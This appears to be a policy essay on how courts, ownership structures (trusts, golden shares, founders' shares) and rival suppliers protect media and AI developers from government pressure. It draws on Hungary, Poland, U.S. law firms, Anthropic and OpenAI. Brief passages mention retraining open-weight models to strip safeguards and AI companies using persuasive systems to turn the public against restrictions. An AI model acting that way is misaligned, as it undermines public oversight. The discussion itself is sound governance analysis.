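Hungarian courts ruled several times between 2011 and 2013 for Klubrádió, a Budapest talk station founded in 1999, in a dispute with the Media Council over its frequency, and the station signed a new contract in 2014. When that contract was about to run out, the council refused to extend it because the station had filed some reports late. Klubrádió then applied for the frequency in an open tender. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union (2026), the council rejected the application over errors in the programme schedule and because the station's net worth had been negative for five years. Hungarian courts upheld the rejection. Klubrádió left the air in February 2021 and continued online.

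A regulator can reasonably want broadcasters to be able to pay their bills. But a station will tend to have weak finances if it gets no state advertising and private advertisers avoid it for fear of the government. Officials could therefore cite a weakness that the government's own spending decisions had helped to cause.

The European Commission took Hungary to court over the radio station Klubrádió and won on 26 February 2026. Verfassungsblog's *The Frequencies of Freedom* (2026) explains that the judges rejected Hungary's defence that the council had followed the rules, and looked at the combined effect on a station critical of the government. The ruling directly addresses governments that weaken democracy through lawful-looking steps, but it came too late to keep Klubrádió on the air. Hungary was not automatically required to return the frequency, according to IRIS Merlin, a European legal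 newsletter. Klubrádió could ask Hungarian courts for a retrial and claim damages, and the Commission could seek fines if Hungary didn't comply.

### The law firms that sued

In March and April 2025 Trump signed executive orders against law firms that had worked for his opponents or employed lawyers who had investigated him. The first, on 6 March, targeted Perkins Coie, which had represented Hillary Clinton's 2016 campaign. The order suspended the firm's security clearances, restricted its access to federal buildings, threatened its government contracts and required other contractors to disclose any business with it.

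Perkins Coie sued on 11 March, and Judge Beryl Howell blocked most of the order the next day. She struck down all of it on 2 May, finding that it was unconstitutionally vague and violated the firm's free speech rights and its clients' right to a lawyer, as the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Perkins Coie LLP v. U.S. Department of Justice* records. WilmerHale, Jenner & Block and Susman Godfrey also sued and won. George W. Bush, a Republican, had appointed two of the four judges, and the Democrats Obama and Biden had appointed one each, according to Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Trump Official, Obama Picks to Decide Big Law Orders Case*.

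The government argues that the president decides who may see secrets and may order inquiries into discriminatory hiring, which it says the firms practised through their diversity programmes. Abhishek Kambli, the Justice Department lawyer who argued the appeal, said "President Trump is not beneath the law", WDBO reports. The Supreme Court held in 1988 that judges have almost no say over security clearances, so the orders' clearance provisions have the best chance of surviving. The rule that makes contractors reveal which lawyers they use is much harder to connect with clearances or hiring.

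On 2 March 2026 the department asked to drop its appeals, but it changed its mind within 24 hours without explanation. Three judges heard the case in May, and the appeal was still open at the end of July.

### Why nine firms settled

Nine other firms made deals with the White House, promising nearly $1 billion in free legal work for causes it supported (Best Law Firms' *Trump Administration Hopes to Revive Executive Orders Targeting Law Firms*). Every firm that sued won in the trial court, so a hopeless legal case can't explain why the nine settled.

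All four firms that sued already had orders against them, but of the nine that settled, only Paul Weiss had one. The other eight settled to avoid an order, so there was not yet one for a judge to suspend. The type of work mattered too. Several of the settling firms make much of their money from large mergers, which often need approval from federal agencies, and clients may not want a lawyer whom those agencies are shunning. Susman Godfrey, which sued, mostly handles lawsuits. This was only a tendency, because Perkins Coie and WilmerHale also sued and have many corporate clients.

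Paul Weiss settled on 20 March, eight days after Howell first blocked the Perkins Coie order, so it had good reason to expect help from a judge. But its chairman, Brad Karp, told staff that the order against Paul Weiss could have destroyed the firm and that competitors were trying to take its clients and lawyers. Even if a judge had stopped agencies from enforcing the order, nervous clients could still have left. Paul Weiss promised $40 million of free work, about 1.5 per cent of one year's revenue, which must have seemed small next to the business it could have lost.

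The law firms' deals with the Trump administration did not give them lasting protection. In July 2026 the Justice Department subpoenaed all nine firms that had settled and the four that had sued, in a case the American Bar Association had brought over the executive orders against law firms. *To Dodge A Fight With Trump, Law Firms Cut Deals* (Masnick 2026) reports that some of the firms that had settled feared an executive order if they resisted. The firms that settled have also been largely absent from lawsuits against the administration, and their absence may benefit the administration more than their free work.

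Like Paul Weiss, AI developers have many business customers who can quickly switch to a rival. The law firms' promises became public, but a developer could settle more quietly by changing its model without disclosing the change.

One developer's victory in court also would not automatically protect the others. Judge Howell confirmed that her order covered only Perkins Coie, and the Supreme Court ruled in June 2025 that judges should generally limit such orders to the parties who sue. Another developer could cite the first one's victory, but it would have to bring its own case.

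### Pressure through third parties

Officials can also hurt a company by pressuring the firms it depends on. The Supreme Court considered this tactic in *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024). Maria Vullo, who ran New York's financial regulator under a Democratic governor, investigated insurance that the National Rifle Association (NRA), a gun-rights group, offered its members. Some of it broke state law. The NRA says that after the 2018 school shooting in Parkland, Florida, she privately told executives at the insurance market Lloyd's that she would overlook other violations if they stopped doing business with gun groups. She also publicly urged banks and insurers to consider the risks of ties to such groups.

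The justices unanimously let the NRA's lawsuit go ahead. An official may criticise a group and try to persuade others to drop it, but may not use regulatory power to force them to punish its speech. To tell persuasion from coercion, courts look at four things:

1. The official's wording and tone.
2. Whether the official has power over the person receiving the message.
3. Whether that person took it as a threat.
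4. Whether the official mentioned bad consequences.

Suppose an official tells a cloud company that its merger will go more smoothly if it stops hosting a developer whose chatbot criticises the president. The developer could sue even though the official spoke only to the cloud company, but it would first have to learn about the conversation. A month after *Vullo*, in *Murthy v. Missouri*, the Supreme Court dismissed a case about the Biden administration's pressure on social media companies because the plaintiffs had not shown that this pressure, rather than the platforms' own policies, had caused the removal of their posts. If the cloud company cited its terms of service, the developer would have the same difficulty showing that the official's pressure had caused it to be dropped.

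Despite its victory, the NRA won no damages from Vullo either. In 2025 an appeals court held that she was immune because the law had not been clear enough in 2018. Future officials will find that defence harder to use.

### Where court protection fails

Judges have good reason to be cautious about blocking national security measures, because they don't receive daily intelligence briefings and voters can't remove them if they block one wrongly. But this caution also makes national security the best justification an official can give for a political act. In the two Anthropic cases, judges reached opposite results partly because they disagreed about how far to trust the Pentagon's judgement.

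**Secret evidence.** In January 2022, India's broadcasting ministry refused to renew the permission of MediaOne, a news channel in Kerala, because the home ministry had denied it security clearance. A Kerala High Court judge upheld the ban after reading a government file that the channel's lawyers never saw, and two more judges of the court agreed. The Supreme Court allowed the channel back on air in March 2022 and ruled for it in April 2023. The government's case turned out to rest partly on MediaOne's critical reporting and its alleged links to an organisation that India had not banned. The Supreme Court held that officials can't avoid giving reasons just by mentioning national security, and proposed that an independent lawyer examine secret files in future. The American law behind Anthropic's remaining exclusion also allows the government to show judges material that the company can't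 see.

A company can run out of money while it waits for a court to rule. For example, a developer with $12 billion in cash that spends $1 billion a month more than it earns would last a year. If a blacklisting cost it another $500 million a month, it would last eight months. It would survive the six months Anthropic waited for its main ruling, but not the fourteen MediaOne waited, unless a judge suspended the blacklisting in the meantime or investors put in more money.

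A government can avoid openly defying a court by replacing a blocked measure with a similar one. After a judge struck down parts of the Pentagon's rules for press passes, the department announced on the next business day that pass-holders would need an escort at all times. According to the Yale Journal on Regulation, the judge held that this violated his order, but an appeals panel temporarily let the new rule stand. Judges can punish defiance through contempt proceedings, but these are slow. Judge James Boasberg's contempt inquiry into the deportation flights of March 2025 was still before the appeals court in September 2026.

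**Changing the judges.** Hungary lowered judges' retirement age from 70 to 62 in 2012, which removed about a tenth of them. The EU's highest court ruled against the measure that November, but the government had already filled many of the posts. Turkey dismissed about 4,000 judges and prosecutors after the failed coup of 2016. When its Constitutional Court ruled in January 2018 that the detention of two journalists had violated their rights, lower courts at first refused to release them. American federal judges serve for life, so a president can appoint new ones only when seats open up or Congress creates more, as some Democrats proposed for the Supreme Court in 2021.

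### The full D.C. Circuit's record

Three judges usually decide an appeal. The losing side can ask all the court's active judges to rehear it, but they seldom agree to. Anthropic has asked for a rehearing, and Morse expects the full court to grant one, given its record of reversing rulings that favoured the executive.

Several recent cases point the same way:

- In April 2025 the full court reinstated two board members whom Trump had dismissed. All four dissenters were Republican appointees, according to Roll Call's *Appeals court reinstates board members Trump fired* (2025).
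- In December 2025 it threw out a panel's ruling on the consumer finance regulator and kept a trial judge's order against the administration in place (Orrick's *D.C. Circuit grants en banc review, maintains district court injunction* (2025)).
- In June 2026 it set aside a ruling that had stopped Boasberg's contempt inquiry.
- In August 2026 it overturned a panel that would have let the administration claw back $20 billion in clean-energy grants, as Law360's *DC Circ. Leaves EPA Grant Injunction Intact* reports. Judges Neomi Rao and Gregory Katsas had formed that panel's majority, as they later did against Anthropic.

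The court's make-up explains much of this. Four of its eleven active judges are Republican appointees, so if it drew panels of three at random, about 28 per cent would have a Republican-appointed majority. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, who dissented in Anthropic's case, is one of the four. If the seven Democratic appointees agreed with her, Anthropic would win by eight votes to three before the full court. But Judge Bradley Garcia, a Biden appointee, joined the majority that sided with the Pentagon in the press case.

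Lists like these also leave out the requests the full court turned down, so they can't show how often a company in Anthropic's position succeeds. Most of the cases concerned spending, staff or dismissals, where judges defer less to the government than they do on wartime purchasing. The Supreme Court can also step in, as it did when it let Trump remove the two board members again within weeks. A D.C. Circuit panel later upheld their dismissal (The Public's Radio's *Appeals court hands Trump a victory*).

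Anthropic would also gain less from a rehearing than the grant recipients did. When the full court took up the grants case, it set aside the panel's ruling, and the money stayed in the recipients' bank accounts. Anthropic has no trial judge's order against its exclusion that a rehearing could put back into effect, so the exclusion would remain in force until the full court suspended it or ruled.

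### What an AI developer can claim

Due process is one of three kinds of claim a developer can usually make in an American court. It requires the government to give notice and a fair chance to respond before taking away someone's liberty or property. A company has a property right in a licence it already holds, but not in a contract it hopes to win. It can also argue that a public label such as "security risk" deprives it of liberty by shutting it out of its trade. The usual remedy is a hearing, after which officials may make the same decision again.

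The second claim is that an agency acted arbitrarily, without good reasons or evidence. This claim rests mainly on the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 rather than the Constitution. The Act doesn't cover the president personally, so companies sue the agencies that carry out his orders. Congress also exempted most decisions under the 2018 export-control law from the Act, so a developer that received a letter like Commerce Secretary Lutnick's would have to argue that he had exceeded his powers or violated the Constitution.

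Free speech is a company's strongest claim when officials have revealed a political motive, because a court that finds such a motive can forbid the punishment altogether. Judge Lin ruled for Anthropic on this ground because of its chief executive's public statements, so she did not need to decide whether Claude's answers are also speech.

Judges have barely begun to decide whether the First Amendment protects the output of AI models. The mother of a 14-year-old boy who had killed himself sued the companion service Character.AI. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway wrote that she was not prepared to hold, at that early stage, that a language model's output is speech, though she allowed the company to rely on its users' right to receive information. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no appeals court reviewed her decision. The Supreme Court held in 2024 that social media companies express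 themselves when they select and arrange other people's posts. In a separate opinion, Justice Amy Coney Barrett questioned whether this would still be true if a company left the choice to AI.

A developer can argue that it shapes its model's answers through training and published rules, much as an editor shapes a newspaper. The main objection is that nobody at the company chooses the particular sentences a user sees, or even reads them before the user does.

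Judges may also worry that if everything a chatbot writes were fully protected, OpenAI could use the First Amendment against the states suing it over harmful advice to teenagers. But courts could allow those lawsuits and still forbid political punishment. In 1992 the Supreme Court held that even when a government may ban a category of speech, such as threats, it can't ban only the threats that express views it dislikes. A similar rule for AI would let a state punish dangerous medical advice from any chatbot, but not only from chatbots that criticise the governor.

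If judges ruled that a model's answers are not speech, a developer would need evidence that officials were really punishing the company's own statements or its published rules. Officials who disliked a chatbot's answers about the president could say they were only correcting a defective product, much as Missouri's attorney general did in 2025.

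## Trusts, special shares and other ownership protections

Courts can protect a company from government punishment, but they can't stop its owner from giving in, as nine law firms did in 2025. Some institutions have therefore tried to take such decisions away from the owner by giving trustees, the holder of a special share or independent directors the power to refuse a sale or the dismissal of an editor. Whether this works depends largely on who chooses these people and who can take away their power.

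### Newspapers that tried to bind their owners

In 1936 John Scott, who owned the Manchester Guardian, gave his shares to the Scott Trust. Two deaths in the family four years earlier had raised the prospect of inheritance taxes large enough to force a sale. The trust became a company in 2008, because the original trust had a limited lifespan, and it still owns The Guardian and appoints its editor. In 1966 Laurence Scott, who chaired the newspaper company, wanted to merge the struggling paper with The Times. His cousin Richard Scott, who chaired the trust, opposed the merger, and it did not happen. The trust also has an endowment of more than £1 billion, which probably protects the paper as much as the trust's legal form does.

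The Guardian's ownership structure did not protect it from pressure by the British state. In July 2013, after officials threatened legal action over documents that Edward Snowden had leaked, Guardian staff destroyed the computers that held them while technicians from the intelligence agency GCHQ watched. The newspaper kept reporting on the documents because it had copies in New York.

In 1941 the newspapers that owned the news agency Reuters agreed that it should never fall under the control of one interest or faction. When Reuters joined the stock market in 1984, a company run by trustees received a Founders Share, a single share that can outvote all the others if someone tries to take over. The trustees are not known to have used it. The merger that created Thomson Reuters in 2008 gave the Thomson family about 53 per cent of the shares, although the rules allowed nobody more than 15 per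 cent. The trustees waived the limit after the family promised to uphold the 1941 principles. They may have judged the family correctly, but the waiver allowed the control by one interest that the rule was meant to prevent.

The British government had found an easier way to influence Reuters than taking it over. Files made public in 2020 show that in the late 1960s and early 1970s it secretly paid Reuters to expand its coverage of the Middle East and Latin America, and hid the money in the BBC's subscription payments. The Founders Share covers takeovers, so it could not have stopped a customer from overpaying for its subscription.

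Rupert Murdoch bought The Times and The Sunday Times in 1981. The trade secretary, John Biffen, allowed the purchase without a competition inquiry, but set conditions. These included a requirement that a majority of the papers' independent national directors approve the appointment or dismissal of either editor. Harold Evans, the editor of The Times, quarrelled with Murdoch and resigned in March 1982, so the directors never voted on his dismissal. In 2013 the directors refused for about eight months to confirm new editors because they feared that Murdoch was merging the two papers. Because Murdoch had made his promises to the government, a minister could end them, and in 2022 the culture secretary released his company from the conditions.

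The Bancroft family controlled Dow Jones, which publishes The Wall Street Journal, through shares with extra votes. These shares kept buyers out until enough of the heirs wanted to sell, and in 2007 Rupert Murdoch bought the company for about $5 billion. The family got him to agree to a five-member committee that had to approve any replacement of the top editors. Four months after the sale closed, the managing editor, Marcus Brauchli, resigned under pressure and received a payoff. The committee learned of his resignation too late to prevent it. It protested, then approved Murdoch's choice of successor.

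In both of Murdoch's purchases, the guardians could veto an editor's dismissal but not a resignation, and an owner can usually offer an editor enough to resign. An AI developer could have the same gap if its trustees had to approve the dismissal of whoever decides how its model answers political questions. A committee that interviewed everyone who left such a post, and could publish what they said, would be harder to bypass.

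Guardians can also lose when outsiders put pressure on the company's owner. Gioino (2026), in *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*, describes research by Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter of Harvard Law School on companies with "mission guardians", who can overrule investors to protect the company's purpose. When Unilever bought the ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it accepted independent directors with this power. In 2021 those directors announced that they would not renew the company's licence in Israel. Several American states, including Republican-led Florida and Texas and Democratic-led New York and Illinois, could not dismiss the directors, but they sold almost $1 billion of Unilever investments from their pension funds. In 2022 Unilever overrode the directors and gave the Israeli licensee permanent rights.

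### Yandex and its golden share

Yandex, Russia's leading search engine, had a Dutch parent company with shares on the American Nasdaq exchange. In 2019 a member of the Russian parliament proposed limiting foreign ownership of important internet companies to 20 per cent, and Yandex's share price fell sharply. In November the company offered a compromise. It created a Public Interest Foundation, whose board combined representatives of universities and business groups with Yandex's own managers, and gave it a golden share. The foundation could:

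- stop any buyer from building up a stake of 10 per cent or more
- block transfers of important technology or Russian users' data to foreigners
- nominate two directors of the parent company
- temporarily replace the head of the Russian business in some circumstances

The bill's author withdrew it. Yandex had kept its foreign shareholders and its founder, Arkady Volozh, by making modest concessions, and in 2019 this looked like a success.

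Yandex's foundation was meant to reassure the state that foreigners would not take over the company, but the state had other ways to influence what Yandex showed its users. A Russian law in force since 2017 made large news aggregators responsible for what they displayed, unless it came from registered media outlets. When Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, Yandex's home page, which tens of millions of people visited, carried headlines that followed the Kremlin's account. The foundation's powers did not cover this. The European Union imposed sanctions on Volozh, who resigned, and the company sold its news service to the state-linked group VK.

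In February 2024 the Dutch parent agreed to sell the Russian business for 475 billion roubles, about $5.2 billion, to a group that included its managers and a fund linked to the oil company Lukoil. Foreign owners who wanted to leave Russia needed official approval and had to sell for no more than half the market price. The sale closed that July. The foundation did not block the sale and had no reason to, since the buyers were Russian.

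Yandex made the foundation acceptable to the government by giving it powers against foreign buyers. An AI developer that created a "public interest" board to calm an angry administration would probably have to make a similar concession, and the board's members would know they were there to reassure the administration.

### Anthropic's trust and its founders' share

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026, and two small groups elect its board. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), the prospectus it filed in October, the Long-Term Benefit Trust can elect and remove a majority of the directors (four of seven). Shareholders elect the other three, but a single Class F share, held by a company the seven co-founders own, carries 50.1 per cent of the vote.

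If an ally of the president bought every voting share on the market, the ally would have 49.9 per cent of the votes and could not elect one director without the founders. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Anthropic's strategic partners, including Amazon and Google, hold shares that normally have no votes. An official could still press these partners to cut off computing power, but not to vote out a director. Because Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, its directors may also consider more than the price when someone offers to buy the company. In ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), the law professor Stavros Gadinis says that Twitter's directors had no such freedom when Elon Musk made a very high offer.

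The founders' share doesn't guarantee them 50.1 per cent of the vote. If most of the founders can't agree on how to use it, its votes follow the split among public shareholders. The share also disappears if the number of founders still at the company stays below three for 90 days. Pressure that divided the founders could therefore let public shareholders fill three of the seven board seats, though the trust would still control the other four.

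The trustees may be easier to reach. The arrangement in Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* is meant to free them from any financial interest in the company, but it can't free them from the government. In October 2026 the trust had four members and one empty seat:

- Neil "Buddy" Shah, the chair, runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative.
- Richard Fontaine runs the Center for a New American Security, a think tank.
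- Ben Bernanke is a former chairman of the Federal Reserve.
- Christopher Stubbs is a Harvard physicist who also advises the government on national security.

If the trustees decide by simple majority, three of them could replace most of the board. Harvard has faced threats to its federal funding and tax exemption, and charities and think tanks could be pressured in similar ways. No trustee is known to have come under this kind of pressure.

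Outsiders would find it hard to tell. Shortly before the filing, the LessWrong blogger loops (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic's corporate structure* that neither the trust agreement nor a voting agreement that might limit whom the trustees can choose was public. Trustees serve one-year terms and elect their successors in consultation with Anthropic. Because terms are short, trustees can easily drop a bad colleague, or one who has become inconvenient, by declining to re-elect them.

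The group that can overrule Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust changed when the company went public. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) described a large majority of stockholders as having that power. Fried thought this made the trust more workable than OpenAI's foundation, since trustees who fear removal will not go too far. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), reads the new arrangement as letting the founders overrule the trust together with the employees, who have a special class of votes. This protects the company better against a government, which could frighten investment funds much more easily than several thousand employees. It also means the trust can seldom restrain the founders if the employees support them.

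The trust could make it harder for officials to persuade an executive to hand over a model's weights quietly. According to loops, the charter in force before the listing obliged Anthropic to notify the trustees before it transferred a sufficiently capable model. Under that rule, several outsiders would have to hear about the handover. An emergency order that demanded the weights within hours, or imposed secrecy, could make the notice useless.

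None of these people has to approve what Claude says. According to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026), the prospectus gives the trustees no part in daily management. Kevin Frazier, a law professor at the University of Texas, said in *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) that he had seen no rule requiring executives to let the board decide whether to release a dangerous model. The trust is not known to have played any part in Amodei's refusal of Hegseth's demands in February 2026, so the refusal is evidence about Amodei rather than the trust, which has yet to be tested.

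### The OpenAI Foundation

OpenAI concentrates power in one place. The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation appoints and can remove every director of the company. It does so through special Class N shares, which only its own board can decide to give up. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, the attorneys general of California and Delaware attached conditions, and the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) sets out the Californian ones:

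1. On questions of safety and security, the company's directors may consider only the mission and must ignore profit.
2. The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can halt the release of a model, even one that meets the company's own safety thresholds. Its chair may not sit on the company's board.
3. The Foundation must give the attorney general 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change of control, a change to the company's mission, a cut in its own rights or a move out of California.
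4. Neither side can end the agreement alone, and a San Francisco court settles disputes.

The third condition gives the attorney general time to act but no veto, so California would have to persuade a judge within three weeks or try to undo the deal afterwards. Delaware's attorney general has a similar role. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) explains that she represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, in this case "all of humanity". A president who wanted a friend to buy OpenAI would have to deal with two state officials he cannot dismiss. This is the strongest part of the arrangement, and it comes more from American federalism than from OpenAI's design.

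The state attorneys general are also politicians. Both were Democrats in 2025, and Bonta sued OpenAI a year after agreeing to the conditions. The memorandum entitles his office to quarterly meetings with senior executives and timely information about the company's operations. A partisan successor could use those meetings to complain about ChatGPT's answers. The conditions also don't cover political fairness, so if the White House asked Altman to make ChatGPT gentler on the president, nobody would have to notify California, and the safety committee might reasonably think the request was outside its job.

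The Foundation's directors are also unlikely to resist the company. Nearly all sit on the company's board as well, and Fried says Altman chose them. Robert Weissman of the campaign group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control is "illusory" because it has never imposed its values on the business. OpenAI has made some effort to address this criticism. Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, serves only on the Foundation's board. The safety researcher Paul Christiano, who joined in September 2026, also serves only on that board and observes the company's board without a vote.

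Weissman's remark does not account for November 2023, when the nonprofit's board dismissed Altman for not being "consistently candid" with it. Nearly all of the company's 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, and Altman was back within four days. Most of the directors who had removed him lost their seats. Fried concludes that the guardians achieved the opposite of what they wanted. The episode is mildly encouraging about partisan control. If a board under government influence dismissed a chief executive for refusing an improper request, the staff could threaten to leave again, as long as a rival was free to hire them.

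### One person with most of the votes

Mark Zuckerberg does not need a trust to keep control of Meta, because his shares carry ten votes each and give him a majority of the votes. He can replace the directors, and nobody can buy the company without his consent. He would keep control even if other shareholders sold their shares, which is how Durov lost VKontakte.

Zuckerberg is still exposed to threats. In a 2024 book Trump wrote that Zuckerberg would spend the rest of his life in prison if he interfered with that year's election. In January 2025, two weeks before Trump took office, Zuckerberg ended Meta's fact-checking programme in the United States. A reporter asked Trump whether this was a response to his threats, and he answered, "Probably." Zuckerberg said the fact-checkers had been politically biased and had removed too much legitimate speech. He had voiced similar doubts for years,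 so both accounts could be partly true. No one else at Meta could have blocked the change.

Elon Musk has comparable power over xAI through SpaceX. He founded xAI as a public benefit corporation in 2023 and dropped that status the following year without announcing it publicly. Anthropic and OpenAI could not drop the status so easily, because OpenAI needs the Foundation's consent to change its mission and Anthropic has to take its trustees into account.

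| Developer | Who chooses the directors | Who can change the rules | Whom a government would have to win over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Trustees choose four, the founders' share normally decides three | Founders and employees together can overrule the trust | Probably three trustees to change the board, or the executives to change Claude |
| OpenAI | The Foundation's board | The Foundation's board, after notice to the attorneys general | Most of the Foundation's directors to change the board, or Altman to change ChatGPT |
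| Meta | Zuckerberg | Zuckerberg | Zuckerberg |
| xAI | Musk | Musk | Musk |

The last column shows that all four companies protect the choice of directors more carefully than the model's behaviour, although a ruling party would care more about the model. A trust could narrow this gap if it had the right to see every change to the model's system instructions and to any rules on political subjects.

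### Protection from legitimate restraint

Ownership protections that stop a president's friends from taking control of an AI developer also stop everyone else. Pension funds that thought Anthropic was reckless could not vote out its founders, and voters can't remove trustees who choose their own successors. Frazier calls the selection of five such trustees "a gamble of sorts" on their character. If AI is as dangerous as the developers say, the public may one day need to stop them, so it seems odd to praise structures that make them harder to control.

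Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, argues that governments could soon lose the ability to restrain AI development, even if they agreed that they must. Training a leading model may take 10,000 to 100,000 specialised chips, which a government can find and monitor. But better methods cut the computing power needed for a given level of ability by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. Even at the slowest rate, a training run that needs 100,000 chips today would need about 3,700 in three years. Running a finished model takes only a few chips, and nobody can prove that every copy has been deleted. Barnett also lists the companies' influence as an obstacle, because their leaders believe in the technology, stand to gain enormously from it, and may use persuasive AI systems to turn the public against restrictions.

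The best reply is that this kind of restraint doesn't depend on who owns the companies. Barnett's plan would cap the computing power used in any training run, move large groups of chips into monitored data centres, and track new chips from the factory. A law like that would bind Anthropic regardless of who elected its directors. Its trust did not delay the export-control directive of June 2026. Ownership protections stop someone from changing a company from the inside, but a government with a good reason to restrain AI can still act openly, through rules that cover every developer. Barnett classes influence over companies as reversible, but considers the creation of a catastrophically dangerous model almost impossible to undo.

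The reply is weaker on lobbying, because a founder whom nobody can remove can spend years opposing such a law before it passes. Ordinary shareholders probably would not do better, since a cap on training would lose them money and they might press for even more lobbying. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University told ABC News that competition, for example from Chinese models with fewer limits, could lead Anthropic and OpenAI to reconsider their safeguards. Protection from investors may help a company keep its safeguards.

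Barnett's monitoring system would create its own risk of partisan control. A government that knew where every large group of chips was, and what it was running, could within minutes shut down a developer it disliked. The plan's international inspectors would object if a government let a friendly developer exceed the cap, but they would have no reason to object if the government shut down a developer that criticized it.

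## Rival suppliers, foreign ties and changes of government

A trust or a founders' share helps only while the people who hold it want to resist. If they give in, some protection remains outside the company. Customers can go to a rival, a foreign government may object, and voters can remove the ruling party. All three have been tried in Hungary and Poland. Poland's ruling party lost power after the October 2023 election, and Hungary's after the April 2026 election.

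### How Hungarian newsrooms kept an audience

Before the 2026 election, the state and owners friendly to it controlled about 80 per cent of Hungary's media, according to *Hungary*, a country profile by the BridgeGap research project. They had almost all the regional dailies and local radio stations but fewer of the weeklies and news sites. In television, RTL competed with the pro-government TV2. Cacciati (2026) reports in *After Orbán, can Hungary reclaim its media?* that RTL, the news site Telex and the investigative outlet Direkt36 kept strong audiences. Such outlets uncovered a series of corruption scandals in the months before the vote.

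Journalists from captured newsrooms started both Telex and Direkt36. Gergő Sáling, who had lost his job as Origo's editor in 2014, co-founded Direkt36 the next year. In July 2020 Index, then Hungary's leading news site, dismissed its editor-in-chief after a businessman close to the government bought a stake in the company that sold its advertising. Index kept its name and website, but more than 70 of its staff resigned, and many of them launched Telex that autumn with donations from readers.

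Hungary's independent outlets get their income from donations, subscriptions and advertisements, according to CJR's *Hungary Got a Fresh Start. Will Its Media?* (2026), and also from international foundation grants, according to Nemeth's *Hungary After Orbán*. Readers' money is hard for a government to stop because it comes from thousands of people. If 20,000 readers each give €5 a month, a newsroom receives €1.2 million a year, enough to employ 50 journalists at a cost of €2,000 a month each.

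The government still put pressure on these outlets. Gábor Polyák, a media scholar interviewed by Cacciati, says that pro-government outlets that relied on state advertising sold ad space to private companies at artificially low prices, which took income from independent outlets. The Sovereignty Protection Office, a state body, portrayed outlets with foreign donors as threats to the nation. A bill to expand the office's powers stalled in June 2025 after protests at home and abroad, according to *Hungary's initial media reforms are promising but lasting safeguards still needed* (2026) by the Committee to Protect Journalists (CPJ).

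RTL and Direkt36 were also operating in 2018 and 2022, when Orbán won easily, so independent reporting alone was not enough to defeat him. But it did help Péter Magyar emerge as his opponent. In 2024 Balázs Kaufmann of the news site 444.hu was the first to report that President Katalin Novák had pardoned a man who helped hide sexual abuse at a children's home. Magyar, until then a government insider, broke with Orbán's party over the scandal and began his political career with an interview on Partizán, an independent YouTube channel.

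### Rival developers and open-weight models

People who distrust one chatbot can ask another, and in Besley and Prat's model each additional independent firm raises the amount a government must pay to silence them all. But staff who left a captured AI developer could not easily start a rival, as Telex's founders did. Training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, and €1.2 million a year from supporters would cover less than 1 per cent of that. A developer with government backing could also undersell its rivals, as pro-government outlets did in Hungary.

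Supporters could afford to run an open-weight model, one whose developer has published the weights. Renting eight suitable chips at $2.50 an hour each costs about $175,000 a year. Officials can press a company to change its next model, but they can't change the copies people have already downloaded. Outsiders can also remove some of the censorship from a model, as Perplexity did by retraining DeepSeek's R1.

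Unlike a newspaper, an open-weight model contains little information about events after its training, so a copy downloaded last year can't answer questions about this year's scandal unless somebody supplies the documents. Most people also reach AI models through apps and websites, which a government can pressure. A model run by volunteers might have an audience as small as that of Peru's Channel N, though Channel N brought down a government by airing an incriminating tape.

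A government would also have serious reasons to restrict open-weight models. Criminals can remove a model's safeguards as easily as Perplexity removed censorship. Many of the strongest open-weight models come from Chinese companies, and in 2025 several American states and federal agencies barred DeepSeek's app from government devices because it sends data to China. A government could therefore ban open models broadly for sincere security reasons and still remove the one kind of model that a ruling party can't alter.

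### TVN's American owner

In July 2021, MPs from Law and Justice, then Poland's ruling party, proposed a bill to bar companies from outside the European Economic Area from controlling Polish broadcasters. Polish law already capped these companies' stakes at 49 per cent, but the American company Discovery owned the broadcaster TVN through a Dutch subsidiary. The bill would have closed that route and forced Discovery to sell most of its stake in TVN, whose news channel TVN24 often criticised the government.

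The government said it wanted to keep Russian and Chinese money out of Polish media. Other European countries, including France, also limit foreign ownership. The rule was written in general terms, but TVN was the only major broadcaster it would have affected. The broadcasting regulator had left TVN24's licence renewal undecided for about a year and a half. In August, Discovery obtained a Dutch licence that would have let the channel keep broadcasting to Poland under EU rules. The regulator renewed the Polish licence in September, days before it expired.

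The opposition-controlled upper house of parliament rejected the bill, but the lower house overruled it in December by 229 votes to 212. On 27 December President Andrzej Duda, an ally of the ruling party, vetoed the bill. He cited a 1990 treaty that protects American investors in Poland and said many Poles were worried about the bill. Overriding the veto would have taken 276 votes if all 460 members had voted, and the ruling party didn't have them.

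Crowds had protested, Discovery had threatened arbitration, and the US government had objected publicly. Nobody outside Duda's office knows which mattered most, but the American objection must have influenced him, because Poland relies on the United States for its defence and Russia was then massing troops around Ukraine.

Foreign ownership could protect an AI developer in the same way if the developer worked in a country that depended on the owner's government. A British government that tried to bully Google DeepMind would have to consider Washington's reaction. No foreign government has comparable influence over the United States, so OpenAI and Anthropic can't expect this kind of help. The protection also depends on who governs the owner's country. An American administration that sympathised with Law and Justice might have said nothing about TVN.

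Foreign customers give a developer income that its own government doesn't control. They might also notice if a company quietly made its American chatbot more respectful of the president, because their own version would still answer differently. The EU's AI Act lets the European Commission, whose officials no American president can dismiss, demand documents from the makers of the most capable models and test the models itself. But having foreign customers also exposed Anthropic to Lutnick's export-control directive of June 2026.

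### Frozen funds and the Media Freedom Act

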